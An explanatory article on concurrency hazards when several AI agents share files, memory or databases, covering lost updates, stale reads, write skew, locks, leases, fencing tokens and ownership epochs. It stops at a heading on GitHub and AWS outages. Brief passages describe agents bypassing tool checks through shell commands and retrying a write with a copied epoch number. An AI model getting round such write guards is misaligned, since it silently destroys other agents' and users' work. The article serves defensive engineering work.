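# Coordination Hazards When Several AI Agents Share Mutable State

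## How concurrent writers lose each other's work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by calling tools that read files, run commands, edit code or change server settings. Developers now often run several agents at once on the same code repository, database or cluster of servers. Anything that several agents can read and change is *shared mutable state*. One agent can erase another's work, or make it wrong, without any operation failing or reporting an error. An agent can also resume after its task has passed to a replacement, and write as if the task were still its own. Database researchers have worked on such problems since the 1970s under the name *concurrency control*, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

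The simplest case involves two agents and one file. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on concurrency in multi-agent systems, describes it with a file named `utils.py`. Agent A has to speed up one function, say `parse_config`, and agent B has to fix a bug in another, say `validate_input`. The file is at version 12.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Stored file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the file | | version 12 |
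| 2 | | reads the file | version 12 |
| 3 | rewrites `parse_config` in its own copy | fixes `validate_input` in its own copy | version 12 |
| 4 | writes the whole file back | | version 13: new `parse_config`, old `validate_input` |
| 5 | | writes the whole file back | version 14: old `parse_config`, new `validate_input` |

A's work is lost. Step 5 raised no error because overwriting a file is an ordinary operation, and both agents report success. This is a *lost update*, or silent clobbering, in which one writer overwrites another's change that it didn't know about.

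Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, wrote the pattern down for databases. Their unit is the *transaction*, a group of reads and writes that takes the database from one consistent state to another and ends with a commit, which makes its writes final. If r1[x] means that transaction 1 reads item x, w stands for a write and c for a commit, then a lost update is any run of this form:

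r1[x] … w2[x] … w1[x] … c1

Agent B corresponds to transaction 1 and agent A to transaction 2. In the paper's example, x starts at 100. Both transactions read 100, then one adds 20 and stores 120, and the other adds 30 and stores 130. If they had run one after the other, in either order, x would have ended at 150.

Agent frameworks have this problem too. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced it in Letta, a framework in which several agents can share one block of memory. Khan asked four agents at the same time to read the shared plan and append their next step. Over six rounds they made 24 appends and 18 were lost, so about one per round remained. Because the test made the agents write simultaneously, the result shows how badly the default behaves when writes collide, not how often they collide. Khan also reproduced a bug that users had encountered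 in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. A to-do list was visible while the agents worked but disappeared when the run finished, because a later step had overwritten the entries from earlier steps with an empty value.

The second writer can also be a person or the editor that person is using. Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, describes a race in the code editor Antigravity between autosave and an agent that is still writing a new file. If autosave runs first, it saves an empty file. The agent then finds that the file "already exists" and skips the rest of its write.

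### Stale reads and write skew

Writers can also harm each other without changing the same item. A *stale read* is a value that an agent still relies on after someone else has changed it. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) demonstrates this with a coding agent and a small web shop. The agent read a configuration file that said orders of 100 or more ship free. The experimenters then lowered the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answered no.

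*Write skew* takes two writers who change different things, each relying on what the other is changing. The example in Berenson and colleagues is a bank that lets one of a customer's accounts go negative as long as the accounts together do not. Suppose accounts x and y hold 50 each. Transaction 1 reads both, finds a total of 100 and withdraws 90 from x. Transaction 2 has read the same two balances and withdraws 90 from y. Both accounts end at −40, and the total is −80. Each withdrawal was legitimate given what its transaction had read, and neither overwrote the other. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) gives the bare pattern:

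r1[x] r1[y] r2[x] r2[y] w1[x] w2[y] c1 c2

If the two had run in turn, the later one would have seen a total of 10 and refused.

### Serializability and the weaker isolation levels

That last remark contains the standard test of correctness. A concurrent run is *serializable* if its outcome is the same as that of running the tasks one at a time in some order. Any order will do. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, put this as a formula. They treat each transaction T as a function from one state of the data to another, and call a run of n transactions correct if some ordering π exists such that

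final state = Tπ(n)( … Tπ(2)( Tπ(1)( initial state )))

The serializability test is useful because it lets programmers think about one task at a time. If each task leaves the data consistent when run alone, then every serializable run of those tasks does too.

Berenson and colleagues also give a way to check a run without trying every order. Two operations conflict if different transactions perform them on the same item and at least one is a write. For each conflict, draw an arrow from the transaction that acted first to the one that acted second. If the arrows form a cycle, no order of running the transactions one at a time can match them. In the opening example, B read the file before A wrote it, which gives an arrow from B to A, and A read the file before B wrote it, which gives an arrow from A to B. The bank example has the same cycle, but its conflicts are spread over two accounts.

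The web shop example has no circle, because its only arrow runs from the agent that read the threshold to the person who changed it. The run is therefore serializable, and it matches the order in which the agent answers first and the threshold drops afterwards. The agent's answer can still be out of date, since serializability guarantees only a coherent history.

Full serializability slows a database down, so databases also offer weaker *isolation levels*, which allow more parallel work but also more kinds of error. Under *read committed*, a transaction never reads another's uncommitted writes, but a value it has read may change a moment later. Under *snapshot isolation*, each transaction reads the data as it was committed when the transaction started. When the transaction tries to commit, the database aborts it if another transaction has written any of the same items and committed since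 that start. Berenson and colleagues call this rule first-committer-wins. In the opening example, A would commit and B would have to start again.

| Isolation level | Stale read | Lost update | Write skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read committed | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Snapshot isolation | permitted, although repeated reads agree | prevented | permitted |
| Serializable | permitted only where some one-at-a-time order still fits | prevented | prevented |

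The entries for lost updates and write skew follow Berenson and colleagues. Their 1995 paper classifies snapshot isolation as free of "fuzzy reads", because a transaction that reads an item twice gets the same value both times. But that value can be stale, and first-committer-wins doesn't catch this because it compares only what the transactions wrote. Khan measured this problem with agents. In a ticket-triage workload, a snapshot-based runtime that skipped the final check for steps without writes let stale outputs through at a rate of 3%, and nothing flagged them.

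The gap is easy to miss because the 1992 SQL standard defined its isolation levels by three forbidden phenomena, and snapshot isolation avoids all three as literally worded but is still not serializable. Berenson and colleagues give a second example of an anomaly it allows. A rule limits a set of job tasks to 8 hours in total. Two transactions each read a total of 7 hours and add a one-hour task. They insert different items, so neither overwrites the other, and the total becomes 9. Agents face this hazard whenever they search before they act, for instance when two of them each look for an existing helper function, find none and write one.

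### Locks, version checks and separate copies

The oldest remedy is an exclusive lock. Agent A locks `utils.py` before step 1 and releases it after step 4. B has to wait, then reads version 13 and writes a version 14 that contains both changes. The lock must cover the read as well as the write, because if each agent locked the file only while writing, steps 4 and 5 would still run one after the other and an update would still be lost. Yang and colleagues point out that locks on single functions would let A and B work in parallel. This helps only if the agents also write back single functions. If each agent replaces the whole file, an update is still lost.

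*Two-phase locking* (2PL) is a locking rule for transactions that touch many items. A transaction takes a shared lock on everything it reads, which other readers may also hold, and an exclusive lock on everything it writes. Once it has released any lock, it can't acquire new ones. In the strict form, it keeps all its locks until it commits. Berenson and colleagues cite the fundamental theorem that 2PL guarantees serializability, provided the locks also cover searches and any items that would match them. In the opening example, 2PL leads to a deadlock. Both agents take a shared lock and read version 12, then each requests an exclusive lock to write and waits for the other to release its shared lock. The system has to abort one agent, which starts over from version 13. An agent that knows in advance that it will write can avoid this deadlock by taking the exclusive lock before it reads.

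A lock can also block other agents forever if its holder crashes. A *lease* is a lock that prevents this by expiring after a set time unless its holder renews it. But a holder that has only paused may still write after its lease expires. A *fencing token*, a number that increases each time the lease is granted, lets the protected resource reject such late writes.

Kung and Robinson objected to locking on more general grounds. If two processes each touch one of n items at random, they touch the same item about once in every n transactions, yet a locking system incurs the overhead of locking every time. Their alternative lets all transactions proceed without locks and checks for conflicts at the end.

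A *version check*, also called compare-and-swap, applies this idea to a single item. A write succeeds only if the item still has the version that the writer last read. In step 5, B tries to replace version 12, but the store holds version 13, so the write fails. B then reads the file again and reapplies its fix. The check and the write must happen as one indivisible step, or another writer could change the item between them. A version check protects only the item being written. In the bank example, both withdrawals would pass because each account still has the version its writer had read.

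Coding tools use similar checks. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference* for its coding agent Claude Code, the Edit tool replaces one exact piece of text with another. Older releases refused any edit to a file that had changed on disk since the agent last read it. From version 2.1.208, the tool accepts the edit if the text to be replaced still matches the current file exactly and unambiguously, and it notifies the agent that the file has other changes. In the opening example, A and B replace different pieces of text, so under the newer rule both edits survive and neither agent has to retry. The rule protects less when an edit depends on lines it does not replace. The Write tool overwrites the whole file without merging changes, and the current rules often allow newer models to use it on an existing file that they have not read in the session.

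*Optimistic concurrency control* (OCC) extends the check from the item written to everything read. In Kung and Robinson's scheme, a transaction has up to three phases. In the read phase, it works freely and makes its changes on private copies. In the validation phase, the system compares everything the transaction has read, its *read set*, with the writes of every transaction that has committed since it began. If there is no overlap, the write phase publishes the private copies. Otherwise, the system discards them and the transaction begins again. B would fail validation because A has written a file in B's read set. The second withdrawal at the bank would fail because its read set includes the account that the first withdrawal changed. The stale answer about free shipping would also fail, because Kung and Robinson treat returning a result as a kind of write that needs validation.

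"On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control" describes two weaknesses in its own scheme, both involving long transactions. The system keeps only a limited number of past write sets, so a transaction with a very long read phase may fail because the records needed to validate it are gone. A transaction may also fail repeatedly, which is called starvation. The paper's solution is to run that transaction again while blocking all others, which amounts to locking the whole database.

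The remaining remedy is to give each writer its own copy. Git supports this with *worktrees*, separate working directories that belong to one repository and have their own branches. A and B each commit to their own branch, and the merge compares both results with version 12. Because the changes are in different functions, Git combines them. If both agents had edited the same lines, Git would have reported a conflict instead of silently losing one agent's work.

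However, a merge compares text. In another example from Yang and colleagues, agent A reads `utils.py` and writes a new `main.py` that calls the function `f_A`, while agent B renames that function to `func_A`. The changes are in different files, so they merge without a reported conflict, but the program no longer runs. Programmers call this a *semantic conflict*. It often has the structure of write skew. Here, A relied on the file that B was changing, and if B searched for callers to update, it did so before A's new file existed. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rate the isolation of such fork-and-merge arrangements as weak, about the level of read committed. They add that much of what agents work on, such as a production database or a running cluster, cannot be copied and merged.

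Agents can overwrite each other's work even when each has a separate copy of the project. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, ran two Claude Code instances in different worktrees of one project. Each needed to change the database, so each created a migration, a numbered script that alters the structure of the tables, and both chose number 267. The scripts described different tables but had the same file name, and the second silently replaced the first. The agents still shared the sequence of migration numbers, which the worktrees did not protect.

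### What changes when the writers are language models

All of these remedies come from systems in which a transaction lasts milliseconds. An agent reads a file, generates text for seconds or minutes, and then writes. Khan models agent work as these three phases and stresses that during generation the read set is neither locked nor easy to recheck. Yang and colleagues argue that many failures of multi-agent systems are unrecognized concurrency failures, and they trace the problem to the difference in speed between slow inference and fast tools.

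A short calculation shows how much the interval matters. Assume that other writers change each file once an hour on average, at random moments and independently of one another. If an agent relies on n files and g minutes pass between its reads and its write, the chance that at least one of those files changes in between is

P = 1 − e^(−n·g/60)

| Time between read and write | Agent relies on 1 file | Agent relies on 20 files |
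|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 30 seconds | 0.8% | 15% |
| 5 minutes | 8% | 81% |
| 30 minutes | 39% | over 99.9% |

The assumption of one write per hour is arbitrary, and real writes come in bursts, often on the files that several agents need for related tasks. The overall pattern does not depend on that assumption. Conflicts become routine at agent speed, whereas at database speed they are so rare that the choice of remedy hardly matters.

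By the same arithmetic, an attempt under OCC with 20 files and a five-minute gap has a 19% probability of passing validation. An agent that restarts from scratch after each failure therefore needs a little over five attempts on average, and each retry repeats minutes of paid inference. Under 2PL, agents repeat work only after a deadlock, but an agent that needs to write to one of the 20 files must wait until the agent that locked it has finished. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, both protocols lost nearly all the time that parallel work had saved. Berenson and colleagues predicted in 1995 that long-running updates competing with short ones "will probably be aborted" under snapshot isolation.

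The column for 20 files is realistic. Lyu and colleagues observe that agents search whole repositories, list every object in a cluster and fetch surrounding material in case it proves useful. All of this enters the read set. Kung and Robinson based their case for optimistic concurrency control on the opposite situation, in which running transactions touch a tiny part of the data. Some overlaps are harmless. If another agent appends a line to a log that the first agent happened to read, the first agent's plan is as good as before. A mechanical validator cannot distinguish harmless overlaps from harmful ones, so it discards the work anyway. An agent may be able to distinguish them, and Lyu and colleagues build their protocol on that ability.

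An agent's context is the running text of instructions, tool results and its own output from which the model generates each next step. This text normally grows only at the end, so a file the agent read an hour ago stays in the context as it was then, even if the file on disk has since changed. The context is therefore like a database snapshot, except that its values come from different moments and nothing checks that they are still current before the agent acts on them.

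An agent may still use an old value after it has been shown the new one. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and Gu (2026) tested models on conversations and agent logs that contained both old and current versions of a value. Even frontier reasoning models sometimes answered with an old value. In component tests on smaller models, the researchers traced the error to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text. Several outdated values can together receive more weight than the current one. When the researchers steered attention towards the current value, most of these errors disappeared.

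*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how conflicting edits affect coding agents. Nine models worked on 200 repair tasks taken from real projects. When an agent reached the critical code, a simulated user changed it, up to three times, in a way that conflicted with the repair. The average share of solved tasks fell by 7.7 percentage points. The two strongest models lost least, 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.3 for GPT 5.5, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the conflicting code was still there at the end. Each change came with a message from the supposed user, so some of the damage may stem from deference to that user rather than from stale knowledge. Concurrent agents usually send no such message, but their edits are also seldom designed to break the task. Shared editing is common, and 59.0% of the released coding sessions analysed in the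 paper contained changes by the user.

Refreshing an agent's context before every step removes much of this problem but does not prevent lost updates. Letta inserts the current content of the shared memory block each time an agent generates. Khan could find no lasting stale read there, but 18 of 24 appends were still lost because Letta applied writes without checking them.

Some actions also take effect before a check at the end of the task can stop them. Khan describes a hypothetical agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent books the old date. OCC only works if a task can keep its writes private until validation and discard them if it fails, but a booking takes effect as soon as the agent makes it.

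Finally, the classical protocols depend on writers obeying them. A database takes locks for every transaction automatically, but agent developers often put the rule in the prompt instead, telling the agent to look for other people's edits, take the lock first, and retry after a failed write. Yang and colleagues call the resulting guarantees "limited and brittle" because they depend on how well a model follows instructions. They also judge that handling locks explicitly is far harder for a model than working under a system that enforces them invisibly. An agent with command-line access can also bypass a rule, intentionally or not, for example by changing a file with an ordinary shell command, which skips all the checks in the editing tool. Lyu and colleagues therefore make it a formal assumption of their protocol that every action on shared state goes through a registered tool. A version check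 in the store itself doesn't require the agents' cooperation, because it rejects outdated writes from any agent.

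## A paused worker writes after its lease has expired

A lease frees a lock if its holder crashes or fails to release it. However, the lease may also expire while the holder is alive but slow, and about to write.

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed expiring rights for a network in which workstations keep local copies of files from a central server. A workstation that runs the typesetting program LaTeX receives the program file with a lease of, say, 10 seconds. Until the lease expires, it can rerun its copy without asking the server. If someone tries to install a new version during that time, the server delays the installation until every leaseholder has agreed or its lease has expired. A crashed workstation can therefore delay the installation by at most 10 seconds.

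A short lease limits the delay after a crash and the time others wait for a holder that has stopped using the file, but it needs more renewals than a long one. Gray and Cheriton estimated this tradeoff from a record of file accesses during the recompilation of a file server. A 10-second lease cut the messages that kept copies consistent by 90% compared with using no leases, and the server's total load was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire.

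The holder has to stop earlier than the server, because the lease takes time to arrive and the two clocks may disagree. The paper gives the usable term as

usable term = max(0, t − (d + 2p) − ε)

where t is the term on the server's side, d is the time a message spends in the network, p is the time one end needs to process a message, and ε is an allowance for clock error. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow by more than ε, the server may accept a write while the holder still relies on its lease.

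The formula covers delays before the holder starts to use the lease, but not a stall after the holder has checked that its lease is valid. In the 1989 design, the server that grants the leases also applies every write, so it can hold a write back. A lock service often can't, because it grants locks on files stored in a different system, and that system applies any write it receives.

### The paused client and the fencing token

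*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes how an update can be lost when a lease expires during a pause. Client 1 takes a lock on a file in shared storage and reads the file, but pauses before writing its changes back. The cause may be garbage collection, in which a program stops while its runtime system frees unused memory. Such pauses have occasionally lasted minutes. The lease expires, and client 2 takes the lock and writes its version. Client 1 then resumes and overwrites that version, so client 2's update is lost even though the lock service worked correctly. HBase, a distributed database, once had this bug.

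Client 1 cannot prevent a late write by checking its lease just before it writes, because the pause may fall between the check and the write. A write can also arrive late without any pause if the network delays the request. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. According to the documentation of Hazelcast's *FencedLock*, a lock for programs on separate machines, no lock service can guarantee that only one client acts as the holder, because nothing distinguishes a slow process from a crashed one. A lease that never expired would avoid the overlap, but a client that crashed while holding it would again block all the others.

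Kleppmann's remedy is the fencing token, the rising number that comes with each grant of the lock. The client attaches it to every write. In the example, client 1 receives 33 and client 2 receives 34. The storage server keeps the highest token h that it has accepted, and handles a write with token t by one rule:

if t ≥ h, apply the write and set h = t; otherwise refuse it

After client 2's write, h is 34, so the server rejects client 1's late write with token 33. This protection works only if the server checks the tokens.

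The lease holder's name cannot replace the fencing token, also called an epoch. In *DHSched* (2026), a scheduler for live avatar services, a session can move from worker A to worker B and back to A. A leftover request from A's first turn then carries the current owner's name, and only its older epoch shows that it is out of date.

### The Redlock dispute

Kleppmann wrote his article as a critique of Redlock, a lock algorithm for the data store Redis. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a guide on the website of its designer, Salvatore Sanfilippo, lists the steps. An operator typically runs five independent Redis servers. A client notes the time, asks all five for the lock under a random value with an expiry time, and notes the time again. It holds the lock if at least three servers agreed before the expiry time had passed. The lock is then good for

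validity = expiry time − time spent acquiring the lock − allowance for clock drift

Kleppmann objected that Redlock produces no fencing tokens. Its random values distinguish one grant from another but don't show which came later. A counter on one server would be lost if that server failed, and counters on several would get out of sync. He thought generating the tokens would probably require a consensus algorithm, which lets several machines agree on a value despite failures.

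Kleppmann also objected that bad timing could make the algorithm decide wrongly, when it should at most make it slow. In one scenario, client 1 gets the lock from the first three servers and cannot reach the other two. The clock on the third server then jumps forward, so its lock expires early, and client 2 gets the lock from the third, fourth and fifth. Both clients now have a majority. In another scenario, client 1 pauses while the servers' replies are on their way to it. The locks expire, client 2 acquires all five, and client 1 then resumes and reads five old replies granting it the lock.

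Sanfilippo, who writes online as antirez (2016), replied the next day. He argued that Redlock only needs the servers to count seconds at roughly the same speed, for instance with an error of up to 10%, which ordinary computers can do. Their clocks don't have to show the same time. He added that administrators can avoid clock jumps by not changing the clock manually and by letting the time service correct it gradually. He agreed that Redis should switch to a monotonic clock, one that never jumps when someone resets the time. On the pause scenario, he replied that the client reads the clock again after collecting the replies. A client that was paused until after the expiry would then detect that too much time had passed and discard the lock.

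Sanfilippo is right about the pause scenario as Kleppmann wrote it, because the second clock reading detects the pause. He acknowledged that a pause beginning after that reading is still dangerous, and added that every lock with an expiry time shares the problem. That part of the critique is therefore a reason to use fencing with any lease rather than an argument against Redlock in particular. His answer on clock jumps, however, makes safety depend on how people run the servers, and the guide on his site still warns that clock jumps can compromise safety.

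They also disagreed about the purpose of such a lock. Sanfilippo found it strange to combine a strong lock with a store that checks tokens. He wrote that people need distributed locks exactly where the resource offers no other control, as when the lock guards a call to an outside service or the movement of a physical object. A store that can refuse late writes can resolve the race itself, so a weak lock is enough to prevent most duplicate work. He added that a store that accepts only increasing tokens must already put all its writes in one order, so it could issue the tokens too.

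This argument is partly compatible with Kleppmann's. Kleppmann had separated locks for efficiency, whose failure means that two machines do the same job, from locks for correctness, whose failure corrupts data. If the store checks tokens, the lock is needed mostly for efficiency. The saving may be only a few cents for web servers, but for agents that spend minutes of paid inference on each attempt, it can justify the lock on its own. Where the resource cannot check anything, Sanfilippo's point stands, but so does Kleppmann's point that the lock alone still permits an overlap. Kleppmann added a note to his article saying that the reply made some good points and that he stood by his conclusions. The guide on Sanfilippo's site now recommends fencing tokens for critical applications, and consensus systems for users who need absolute guarantees.

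### Work item W-311

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, applies this idea to a system that assigns programming tasks to agents. The scheduler uses a lease to track which agent should be working on a task, but the lease does not determine whose writes the repository may accept. Each task therefore also has an ownership epoch, which increases every time the scheduler reassigns the task, and every write to a protected target includes that epoch.

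In this example, worker A stalls while handling work item W-311 and loses its lease, and the scheduler gives the item to worker B under a higher epoch. A then wakes and tries to write. A has received no notice that it lost the task, and its context still contains the original assignment, so the write is correct according to the information it has. An agent that keeps acting after its work has been reassigned, as A does here, is called a stale agent.

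Suppose that W-311 is a bug fix in the file `utils.py`, which is at version 12, and that A works under epoch 41 and B under epoch 42. If B finishes before A wakes, either defence is enough to stop A's write. B's write has raised the file to version 13 and the highest accepted token to 42, but A still expects version 12 and carries token 41.

The harder timing is the one in which A wakes while B is still generating its fix:

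| Step | Worker A, epoch 41 | Worker B, epoch 42 | Stored file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the file and begins work | | version 12 |
| 2 | stalls, and its lease expires | receives W-311 | version 12 |
| 3 | | reads the file and begins work | version 12 |
| 4 | wakes and writes | | version 13, if the store accepts |
| 5 | | writes | depends on the check |

At step 4 a version check accepts A's write, because nobody has changed the file since A read it. Kleppmann's rule accepts it too, because B's authority is recorded only in the scheduler. The store has never received a write with token 42, so the highest token it has recorded is at most 41.

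The two checks then produce different results for B's write at step 5. Under the version check, the write fails because the file has moved from version 12 to version 13. No update is lost, but A's write stands even though the scheduler had replaced A with B, and B must start again. Under the token check, B's write succeeds and overwrites A's. If B replaces the whole file, the final content is entirely B's, although A has reported success for a change that no longer exists. If B replaces only a few lines, the file may end up with parts of two different fixes.

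This timing also misleads a tool that looks for anomalies in a log. Khan defines a *stale-generation* anomaly as an operation whose input another agent changes between the operation's read and its write. Only B's operation has such a change, because A's write lands between steps 3 and 5. If B's write goes through, the tool would therefore flag B, the authorised worker. B did act on stale data, but the log would need a record of ownership to show which agent should have stopped.

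Running both checks doesn't block A's write either, since A passes both. The store has to register epoch 42 before A's write arrives. The table compares the rules, assuming in the last two rows that the store registers the new epoch when B takes over, before B reads the file.

| What the store checks | B writes before A wakes | A wakes while B is working |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A overwrites B | B overwrites A |
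| Version last read | refuses A | accepts A, then refuses B |
| Token at least as high as any accepted before | refuses A | accepts A, then B overwrites A |
| Version and highest token | refuses A | accepts A, then refuses B |
| Current epoch | refuses A | refuses A, accepts B |
| Current epoch and version | refuses A | refuses A, accepts B if nobody else has changed the file |

B can register the epoch by first sending 42 to the store, which immediately raises the store's highest token. The store can also update that token when it serves a read, so that B's read in step 3 registers the epoch. Kleppmann's closing advice to use tokens on all accesses under the lock allows for this, although his worked example mentions them only on writes. A third option is to keep the epochs and the protected data in one database and compare the writer's epoch with the current one in the same transaction as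 the write. Jarmak notes that a single durable database is enough for a modest number of agents.

B needs to register before it reads. If B reads version 12 first, A can still write before B registers, leaving B with an outdated copy. If B registers first, its read includes any write A completed before the registration. The result is then the same as if A had worked first and B second, and no work is lost.

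Sanfilippo's 2016 reply also describes a form of registration. A client with a Redlock lock can store its random value in the resource when it starts work, and later write only if that value is still there. In the W-311 case, B's value would replace A's at takeover, so A's late write would fail. On this timing, the scheme does better than a check against the highest token among past writes. It goes wrong if A stalls after receiving the lock but before storing its value, and resumes after B has stored its own. A then replaces B's value, and B's write fails. With ordered tokens, the store would refuse A's registration because A's token, 41, is lower than B's, 42. Sanfilippo doubted that the order of grants matters much, because clients may start work in a different order anyway, but it does matter when a scheduler has deliberately replaced one agent with another.

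A working version of the combined check exists in agent-coherence, a software package that keeps shared files consistent among agents. Its developer, Vlad, in *The write your agents lost*, describes an agent that stalls overnight while it holds the write lock. Recovery software takes the lock back, nothing else changes the file, and hours later the agent wakes and passes every version check. The package therefore raises the file's epoch at the moment it reclaims the lock, and checks epoch and version in one indivisible step with the write. In condensed form, A's write becomes

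store the new text if version = 12 and epoch = 41

and it fails because the epoch is already 42. Vlad reports that a model checker, a program that explores every possible interleaving in a small model of the system, found no violation. As a control, he removes the guard and confirms that the checker then reports an error. The guarantee applies only to agents that write through one coordinator on one machine.

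The package's public write functions also take no epoch argument, so agents cannot set the epoch themselves. This is a sensible precaution with language models, because an agent that reads "epoch 41 is out of date, current epoch is 42" in an error message might retry its write with 42, much as it would correct a mistyped file name. The agent cannot do this if the tool layer attaches the epoch from its own record of which agent received which task.

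The version and the epoch cannot replace each other, because the version shows whether the data has changed since the writer read it, while the epoch shows whether the writer still has authority. In Jarmak's design, the epoch belongs to the work item, so a worker on another item can hold a current epoch and edit the same `utils.py`. Only a version check catches that conflict. The system therefore still evaluates a write with a current epoch in the normal way, and may refuse it.

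When the scheduler retries a failed attempt for the same owner, Jarmak's scheme gives the new attempt its own identifier but leaves the epoch unchanged. A late result from the failed attempt would then pass the epoch check, so the attempt identifier must also match before a task is recorded as done.

The system that receives the write has to make all of these checks. If the scheduler confirms A's ownership before sending it a task, A may no longer be the owner by the time it writes. Jarmak recommends testing the arrangement by deliberately giving the scheduler outdated information, restarting it during active work and delivering results after reassignment. A tool called Sieve used a similar method on the control programs of Kubernetes, a system for running clusters of servers, and found bugs in mature software. Jarmak bases the case for epochs in agent systems on this kind of engineering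 precedent and does not measure how often stale agents write in practice.

### How long a lease an agent needs

Gray and Cheriton chose a 10-second lease, which suited programs that open files briefly. The guide on Sanfilippo's site gives 10 to 30 seconds as common values for Redlock. Agents can take longer than that to produce a single answer.

Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, ran into this problem with an early version of agent-coherence. An agent that wants to change a shared file receives a lease, which gives it exclusive access for 30 seconds by default. If the finished change doesn't arrive in time, the coordinator treats the agent as crashed, restores the last committed version and releases the file. In benchmarks on slowed-down cloud machines, where the model's responses took more than 20 seconds, the coordinator consistently discarded valid changes because the lease expired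 before the model had finished. Parakhin would like a formula that relates model speed, lease length and the chance of a lost write, but has no statistical model of response times, so tuning still relies on rules of thumb.

As a rough model, suppose the time between receiving the lock and finishing the write is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 seconds. A healthy agent then has a probability of e^(−L/20) of exceeding a lease of L seconds.

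| Lease | Healthy writes cut off | Longest wait after a real crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 61% | 10 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 22% | 30 seconds |
| 1 minute | 5% | 1 minute |
| 2 minutes | 0.2% | 2 minutes |

Both the average and the distribution are assumptions. Response times under heavy load may well have a longer tail, which would require even longer leases.

Without fencing, a lease that is too short can corrupt the file. Fencing prevents the corruption, but a short lease still wastes work because the store rejects the slow agent's write and the successor repeats the task. If a task reliably takes 40 seconds and the lease lasts 30, the scheduler will replace every worker before it finishes, and the task will never complete.

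Renewal reduces the conflict. A holder that renews every 10 seconds can work for an hour on a 30-second lease, and a crash still frees the lock within 30 seconds. With agents, it is hard to decide what should count as a sign of life. According to its PyPI page, the Python package agent-coherence, from version 0.6, sends a heartbeat with every read and write, and a periodic sweep takes back locks from agents that have gone silent. But a model generating a long answer neither reads nor writes, so under this rule it looks the same as a crashed one. A separate background process could renew the lease during generation, but it would also renew it for an agent stuck in a loop, so a limit on the total time is still necessary.

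Other systems accept a weaker lease and limit what it guards. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes five automated workers that plan, write, review and release code for a commercial design product, coordinating through records on GitHub. A worker claims a phase of a task by leaving a lease marker in those records. Before it writes, it fetches the records again and checks that it still owns the marker. Pang and colleagues call this a cooperative protocol and acknowledge that a race remains between the check and the write. Two workers can both find no marker and both leave one. Like Kleppmann's paused client, a worker can also confirm its ownership, stall, and write after the lease has passed to another worker.

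Their approvals add some protection because each applies to an exact commit. In one recorded episode, a new commit invalidated the earlier approval and test results, so the workflow stopped. But this checks only the version, so a stale worker still passes if the commit it relied on is the latest. The most important safeguard is that no automated worker may release to production. The paper's audit covers 50 marker records from 26 work items, and its authors do not claim it establishes general safety.

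### Effects that a fence cannot stop

Refusing a late write does not undo earlier ones. If A changed `utils.py` under epoch 41, while it was still the owner, and stalled before updating the files that call it, the fence will keep A from finishing. The half-finished change stays in place, and B has to find it and either complete or reverse it.

A payment or an email is harder to deal with because it leaves the system. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two payments. A coordinator allots one payment to each of two workers. The second worker makes its payment. The first sends a payment request, but the reply is lost. After a timeout, the coordinator declares the first worker dead and transfers its allowance to the second, which pays again. Then the first worker's payment goes through. The system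 has now made three payments on a budget of two, although each step was plausible given the information available locally.

A higher epoch would not have helped, since the request had already been sent when the coordinator gave up on the worker. Zhu and Wang use epochs to refuse requests from earlier owners, but never as evidence that an earlier request had no effect. The allowance stays reserved until the payment service confirms the payment or proves that none took place. That proof has to be fenced, because a service with no record of a payment may still receive the request a second later. If neither confirmation nor proof arrives, the system writes off the allowance. This protects the budget but sometimes leaves part of it unused. Zhu and Wang tested the protocol against crashes, repeated messages and late completions in small models and a two-process prototype, without live language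 models.

The other limit, which Sanfilippo raised, is that many outside services neither accept an epoch nor check it. Developers can put a gateway in front of such a service that holds the only credentials and checks the epoch before forwarding a request. This stops A if it sends its request after the takeover, but not if the gateway forwarded the request just before the takeover and the network delivers it after B's. Hazelcast's documentation describes the same reversal, which can happen even if the first client has crashed. The gateway could hold B's requests until it has an answer to everything it forwarded for A, but a single lost answer would then block B.

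Some services accept an *idempotency key*, a label that lets them recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The key has to name the intended effect, such as "the pull request for W-311", because A and B have different epochs and two agents seldom produce identical text. This prevents a duplicate, but the service acts on whichever request arrives first, which may be A's rather than the authorised worker's.

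If a service offers no such key and no way to check what it has already done, Jarmak recommends recording the outcome as unknown. In one local test, Jarmak killed a worker after it requested an outside change but before it recorded the result. A simple recovery procedure sent the request again and reported success. A guarded procedure did not resend the request, kept the case marked as unresolved, and stopped until someone could check what had happened.

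## Two cloud outages with conflicting writers: GitHub in 2018 and AWS in 2025

Conflicting writers have caused long outages at GitHub, which hosts code repositories, and at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. The writers were databases and ordinary automation programs, not AI agents, and both companies published detailed accounts of the outages. At GitHub, servers on two coasts accepted writes to the same data as if each were the only authority. At AWS, a lock let only one worker write at a time, but that worker relied on a check it had made much earlier.

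### GitHub: a 43-second break and a day of recovery

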